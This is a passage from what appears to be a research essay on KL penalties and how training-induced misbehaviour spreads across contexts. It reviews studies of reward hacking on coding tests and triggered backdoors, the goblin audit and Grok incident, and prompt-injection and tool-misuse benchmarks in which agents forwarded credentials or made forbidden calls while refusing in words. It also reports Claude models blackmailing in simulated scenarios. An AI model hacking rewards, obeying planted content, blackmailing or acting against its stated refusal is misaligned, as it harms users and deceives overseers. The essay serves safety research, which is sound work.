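| Hacking, no penalty | 49.8 ± 7.8% | 41.8 ± 6.2% | 54.7 ± 7.2% | 53.6 ± 8.7% |
| Hacking, ordinary penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hacking, default-prompt penalty | 0.2 ± 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no KL penalty, the policy's drift from the original model spread almost completely to three prompts it never trained under. If the original model's true hacking rate was 0.1%, hacking half the time under the training prompt requires a divergence of at least 2.7 nats. The minimum for the other three prompts is between 2.2 and 3.1 nats.

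Both penalties prevented this. The ordinary penalty applied only under the programmer prompt, but there was no hacking under the other three prompts either. With the default-prompt penalty, the hacking rate under the training prompt was 0.2%, or one answer in 450. Where none of the 450 answers showed hacking, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence.

### Why both penalties stopped the hacking

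The result for the ordinary penalty is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a small average divergence carries over to other prompts. The policy didn't learn the exploit under the training prompt, so it had no exploit to show under the others. The reference also never hacked under the four prompts, so a policy that stayed close to it would be safe on all of them. Values of $k(s,x)$ under each prompt would have shown directly whether the small divergence carries over, but Zhao and colleagues don't report them.

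The objective as written doesn't rule out the exploit either. With a reward of 3 and $\beta = 0.05$, the closed-form optimum multiplies the reference's odds of a rewarded response against an unrewarded one by $e^{60}$, though GRPO code often rescales rewards, which changes the factor. On a problem that the reference can't solve, the optimal policy would use the exploit almost every time, even if the reference did so only once in a billion answers. The penalty probably worked by keeping the exploit too rare for training to find and reinforce. If so, longer training or a more obvious loophole could make it fail.

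Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the default-prompt penalty suppressed hacking under a prompt where the penalty didn't apply. They suggest that the penalty makes hacking rarer in every context, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to sample it. This effect depends on the contexts sharing parameters, and the contexts here were very similar. If the penalty used the same coding problems as the reward, as the formula suggests, they differed only in the system prompt.

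### The difference in accuracy

Averaged over the four prompts, accuracy was 39.5% before training. After training, it was 44.0% with no penalty, 40.3% with the ordinary penalty and 44.2% with the default-prompt penalty. The ordinary penalty therefore seems to remove most of the gain from training, while the default-prompt penalty preserves it.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The default-prompt penalty leads the ordinary one by 3.1 to 5.3 points, but with three runs per method, none of the four gaps is statistically significant. The gaps also aren't independent, because they all come from the same trained models. The scores before training have a standard error of about 4 points, because they come from 150 problems.

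The ordinary penalty may also have been at a disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues report it only at a coefficient of 0.05, while they tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1 for the new penalty. Even at 0.01, hacking under the new penalty stayed at or below 0.7% for the four prompts, and larger coefficients mainly reduced accuracy. A weaker ordinary penalty might also have stopped the hacking with less loss of accuracy.

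The two penalties may also have different gradients. Zhao and colleagues describe the ordinary penalty as the standard term in GRPO. If they used the usual code for it, its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the arguments swapped, a version that Shah and colleagues found gives lower accuracy. An experiment to isolate the effect of context would have to estimate both penalties the same way and compare them at several coefficients.

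In principle, a KL penalty can allow the accuracy gain and still discourage the exploit. Raising accuracy from 39.5% to 44.2% requires a divergence of only about 0.005 nats, because the reference already solves many of the problems. Hacking in 42% of answers requires more than 400 times as much. Real training also changes much else in the text, so its divergence is larger than this minimum.

### When training demonstrates the bad behaviour

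The default-prompt penalty had a very different effect in supervised fine-tuning. Here Zhao and colleagues minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi(y|s_{\text{tr}},x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s_0,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s_0,x)\big)\right].$$

The first term trains the policy to show the behaviour under the training prompt, and the second anchors the policy to the reference's answers under the default prompt. The training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The table compares the behaviour's rate under that prompt with its average rate under more than a dozen other prompts.

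| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no anchor | Other prompts, no anchor | Training prompt, with anchor | Other prompts, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The KL penalty applied to only one context but greatly reduced hacking in many others. This is the clearest evidence so far that a KL penalty in one context can limit drift in others, although Llama still hacked in about a quarter of its answers under the other prompts.

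Under the training prompt, the anchor hardly reduced the behaviour. The rate fell by about one point for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B and rose in the other three cases. A simpler method, mixing the original model's answers under the default prompt into the training data, gave rates of 63% for goblins and 85% for reward hacking in Qwen3-4B. If the original model mentioned goblins in 0.1% of answers, a rate of 61% under a prompt that adds one bland sentence to the default requires at least 3.5 nats of drift.

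The same thing happened with backdoors, where a developer or attacker wants a model to misbehave only when a trigger is present. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with four triggers in the system prompt. The anchor reduced misalignment from 28–49% to 2–5% when the trigger was absent. When the trigger was present, misalignment stayed high, at 57–67% without the anchor and 60–69% with it.

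When the trigger was only a session number, the anchor raised the odds ratio between triggered and other prompts from 1.4 to about 65. Ordinary chat data had a similar effect in Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures.

Zhao and colleagues present this confinement as an advantage, and it is one for a developer who wants a behaviour in only one context. But if the training data includes harmful examples by accident, the anchor makes the resulting misalignment conditional on context, when otherwise any test could have found it. A test with no system prompt could then miss the misalignment, because the penalty protects the model's behaviour in that context.

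The supervised and reinforcement learning results differ because demonstrations teach the behaviour directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy has to discover an exploit. If an exploit were common enough under the training prompt for the policy to find it anyway, the default-prompt penalty might produce a policy that hacks only under the training prompt. The LeetCode experiment doesn't test this case, because the original model never hacked under that prompt.

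### Which contexts to anchor

Zhao and colleagues anchor the default prompt because they believe a shared default persona influences every context. The low rates under other prompts support this choice, but Zhao and colleagues didn't compare it with other anchors. They studied only fixed system prompts, and they mention contexts that build up over a conversation or come from a document as open cases.

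An anchor has a drawback wherever a developer places it. Under the default prompt, the new objective contains a penalty but no reward, so the ideal policy exactly matches the reference there, and users who add no system prompt would see no improvement. In the LeetCode results, accuracy under the default prompt rose by 1.8 points, which is within the noise, so the experiment can't show whether this drawback occurs in practice.

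The bounds for prompt mixes suggest choosing anchor prompts from beyond the training contexts, since they relate the deployment average to the average over whatever contexts the developer measures. Suppose a developer draws anchor prompts equally from ten groups, such as coding sessions, role-play and medical questions. If deployment changes only how common each group is, the density ratio can't exceed 10. If the divergence averages 0.02 nats over the anchors, it then averages at most 0.2 nats in deployment.

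This would protect a group that is rare in training but common in deployment, like class B in the earlier example. It wouldn't protect contexts that belong to no group, or protect against an attacker who searches for the worst prompt within a group.

Anchors are also worthwhile in contexts that resemble the training data, because conditional misalignment appears there. The supervised results show that this is difficult when the data demonstrates bad behaviour in a context, because an anchor in that same context conflicts directly with the data and the developer has to decide which should take priority. Removing the bad examples is better where the developer can identify them.

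To anchor the policy on safety prompts, Sabbaghi and colleagues had the safety-trained model write new responses for 5% of their safety data and added these to the GSM8K data. Fine-tuning then reduced safety less, and least for the model trained with FRPO. This was supervised training with no KL term, but imitating a model's samples pulls the policy toward that model on those prompts.

### Where the reference itself behaves badly

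None of these anchors improves a bad reference. For example, Zhao and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-4B accepts 76.1% of harmful requests under the malicious system prompt, and anchoring a policy to it under that prompt would preserve that rate.

Reducing the rate to 1% requires a divergence of at least 1.4 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for that minimum is only 0.07 units of reward, so it doesn't necessarily prevent the reduction. But the policy also needs a reward for refusing in that context, which the anchor alone doesn't provide and training on ordinary prompts may not provide either.

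In safety training, the developer wants the policy to move away from the reference. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose Mistral partly because it has no built-in guardrails. They found that policies trained with a smaller $\beta$, which diverged more from the original model, kept more of their safety under later fine-tuning. They considered only values of $\beta$ that left helpfulness and the variety of responses intact, so the finding doesn't support removing the penalty.

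In the LeetCode experiment, Zhao and colleagues also tested a system prompt that describes the loophole and makes passing the evaluation the model's only objective. With the default-prompt penalty, noticeable hacking remained only under this prompt, at a rate of 7.6% with the smallest coefficient and less as the coefficient rose. Anchoring the model in a clean context therefore had some effect even under a prompt that invites the exploit. The original model's hacking rate under the same prompt is needed to tell how much of the remaining hacking comes from training and how much from the original model following its instructions.

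Another option is to compare the policy's answers under a malicious prompt with the reference's answers under the default prompt, so that the penalty pulls the policy toward good behaviour. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they aligned persona prompts with the default, which made later behaviours spread more widely. This method would make the policy ignore system prompts that users and operators have good reasons to write, so a developer would have to choose the contexts for it one by one.

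## Observations of deployed assistants

The goblin habit that Zhao and colleagues trained into small models first appeared unintentionally in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward for one optional personality and gives figures on how it spread beyond the prompt under which it was rewarded.

### The goblin audit

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A bigger increase came with GPT-5.4, and many of the mentions were in conversations with users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt describes a playful, enthusiastic mentor.

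Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Relative to the average across all responses, the rate of mentions was 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 for Nerdy and 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 for all other responses, a ratio of about 78.

A playful prompt could explain some of that, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with those words. The comparison doesn't show whether the words themselves or the style around them raised the reward, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. The distinction hardly matters for training, because reinforcing a response makes all of its words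 more likely. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference in reward was.

OpenAI also tracked mentions over the course of training. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. In terms of log odds, training seems to have raised the constant that applies in every context and left the effect of the prompt about the same. The factor of 78 is therefore no sign that the habit stayed where training had rewarded it, because two rates can both grow tenfold and keep the same ratio. (In Zhao and colleagues' small models, goblins taught only under persona prompts mostly did stay there.)

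Such a change would barely raise the average KL divergence. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, but if 0.78% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of other responses mentioned goblins, and both rates then rose tenfold, the divergence would be at least 0.11 nats under the Nerdy prompt and 0.0014 nats elsewhere. Averaged over ChatGPT's mix of responses, the minimum would be about 0.004 nats.

OpenAI describes a second route, in which responses that a model writes during reinforcement learning can later be reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of the rewarded responses mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its responses supply more such examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and the investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. Once these examples are in the fine-tuning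 data, a model can learn the habit from them without the reward. It may not need the Nerdy prompt either, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused responses kept that prompt.

If a model trained on the reused responses became the next reference, the habit would change from a case of drift to a case of low reference value, as with conditional misalignment. OpenAI doesn't disclose which reference it used or whether these runs had a KL penalty.

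Later events fit this account. After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions rose again with that model, although it never had the Nerdy personality. The two models surely differ in other ways, so the increase isn't a controlled test. A controlled test would require a second training run, identical except for the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI reports none. The audit establishes that a habit can become common in a major product without showing up in the usual evaluations.

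### Grok after a change of instructions

OpenAI suppressed the goblins for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, by adding an instruction to the developer prompt. Such edits can also do damage. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that an update to an "upstream code path" at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 had changed the bot's behaviour. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that the update was active for 16 hours.

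According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction accidentally included in the system prompt led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that users hadn't asked for.

If xAI's explanation is right, Grok received no training between its usual behaviour and these posts, so any divergence xAI had measured on its training prompts would have been the same on July 8 as on July 6. The mix of contexts in deployment changed instead. A system prompt is part of every context, so a single edit to it can change every context a bot answers, a far more abrupt shift than the arrival of new users.

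xAI's explanation doesn't settle whether the policy had drifted from its reference. A reference tuned to follow instructions might have copied the tone of extremist posts just as readily, which would make this a case of low reference value. Or earlier reinforcement learning might have made the policy more compliant than its reference. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is consistent with both possibilities. Running the reference under the July 7 prompt would distinguish them, but no such test seems to be public. xAI also had a reason to prefer its explanation, since deleting a faulty instruction is easier than retraining a model.

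### From chat to agents that use tools

An agent's context contains tool descriptions, files and the results of earlier actions, but much safety training has consisted of conversations without any of these. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to its user's files, email and web browser. The user's requests were harmless, but in each of 120 cases an outsider had planted misleading content in one item that the agent would read. The tests ran in sandboxes, so the agents' actions had no effect outside them.

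The planted content achieved its full aim in 40.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.8% with Kimi K2.5, 67.5% with DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% with GPT-5.1. Sonnet never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. Sonnet's overall rate was 45.8% and 48.6% in two other agent frameworks, but each framework had at most 120 cases, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

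Conversation length also mattered, as it did for persona drift. On eight financial cases, shortening the conversation from 64 turns to 10 lowered the rate from 77.5% to 50.0% for Sonnet and from 95.0% to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. A safety test with short exchanges would therefore understate the risk in a long working session.

Wei and colleagues conclude that models which refuse harmful requests in chat comply at these rates as agents. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it has no chat condition and because being deceived is a different failure from accepting an openly harmful request. They also refined the planted content against frontier models until it worked, so the rates measure resistance to a capable adversary and are weak evidence about ordinary use.

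In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied the gap between chat and agents by giving six models harmful requests in settings such as finance and infrastructure, with simulated tools available. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden tool call under three versions of the system prompt.

| Model | Neutral | With safety instructions | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
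| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Three sentences of safety instructions multiplied GPT-5.2's odds of a safe run by six with no change to its weights. Much of the difference between models comes from how often they use tools at all. Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd improvement in the last column has a similar cause, since it made fewer calls when encouraged to make more.

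Cartagena and Teixeira also scored the text of each run. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had attempted a forbidden call. For Claude the figure was 7%. The refusal came after the calls, so a model may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on. That is less alarming than refusing first and then acting anyway, but the model still sent the forbidden query.

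These figures don't compare an agent with a chatbot either, because text and calls came from the same run. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text* by giving five open models 384 harmful requests in plain chat and matched versions with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The last column of the table is calculated from their totals.

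| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |

In every model, an unsafe tool call was less likely on a request that the model had refused in chat. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was about half as high on those requests, but Qwen's was only slightly lower. Comparing models by their refusal rates is less useful for predicting tool use, since Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat but behaved very differently with tools. Command R's rates of unsafe calls were low mostly because it seldom used tools. Under ordinary prompting, every harmful request on which it called a tool led to an unsafe call.

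The two conditions differed in wording as well as tools. The chat versions never mentioned tools, while the others asked for particular ones by name, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a developer who tests only in chat faces the same practical problem.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a direction in the models' activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Activation along this direction was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and lower values predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the chat value prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. A weakened refusal signal therefore seems to explain some of the unsafe calls, but only a minor part in most of the models.

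### Whether safety training covered the setting

The other work that Wei and colleagues cite, Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), trains agents directly. It used 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly, such as a request to raise a patient's medication that didn't state the new dose. All 19 open-weight models, as released, scored between 1.2 and 1.8 on a safety scale from 0 to 3, according to one of the two judge models. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking. GPT-5 scored 2.6, so not every model has this weakness.

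Plaut then trained four of the open models with DPO on examples of safe agent behaviour, and their safety on new tasks rose sharply. After a second round of DPO, this time for helpfulness, the models kept on average 84% of their safety advantage over models trained only for helpfulness.

The reference in the second round was the safety-trained model, so the KL penalty may have helped preserve safety. Plaut doubts this, because the policy changed a lot in the first round despite an equally strong penalty toward the original model. But helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in his data, so the second round created little pressure to reduce safety, and even a weak penalty can preserve a behaviour when there is no pressure to change it. Repeating the second round with the original model as the reference would show how much the penalty contributed.

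More training on written refusals is a less reliable remedy. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), such training carried over to decisions about tool calls in three combinations of model and training recipe, and left the tested harmless behaviour intact. The same recipe made two other models stop calling tools on harmless requests and made a third produce repeated fragments of tool calls. Each result comes from a single training run.

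Some Claude models resorted to blackmail in simulated company scenarios, and Anthropic blames a similar gap in coverage. Its *Teaching Claude why* describes two possible causes. Flawed rewards in post-training may have encouraged the behaviour, or it may have come from the pretrained model and post-training failed to discourage it. If the pretrained model is the reference, the first would be drift and the second low reference value. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. Most of the alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools, and a longer account on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes Claude as "reverting to its pretraining prior" in the agent scenarios.

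If that diagnosis is right, the policy should diverge little from the pretrained model in those scenarios, at least at the point where the agent decides what to do. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a measurement of this divergence. It did repeat a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off, according to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026). That result fits a gap in the training's coverage better than a shortage of training. It also counts somewhat against flawed rewards as the cause, since they should have made the misbehaviour more common.

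Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this evaluation. But success on a known scenario is limited evidence about behavior in others. When Anthropic later explored a wider range of simulated deployments, it again found agents behaving in concerning ways.
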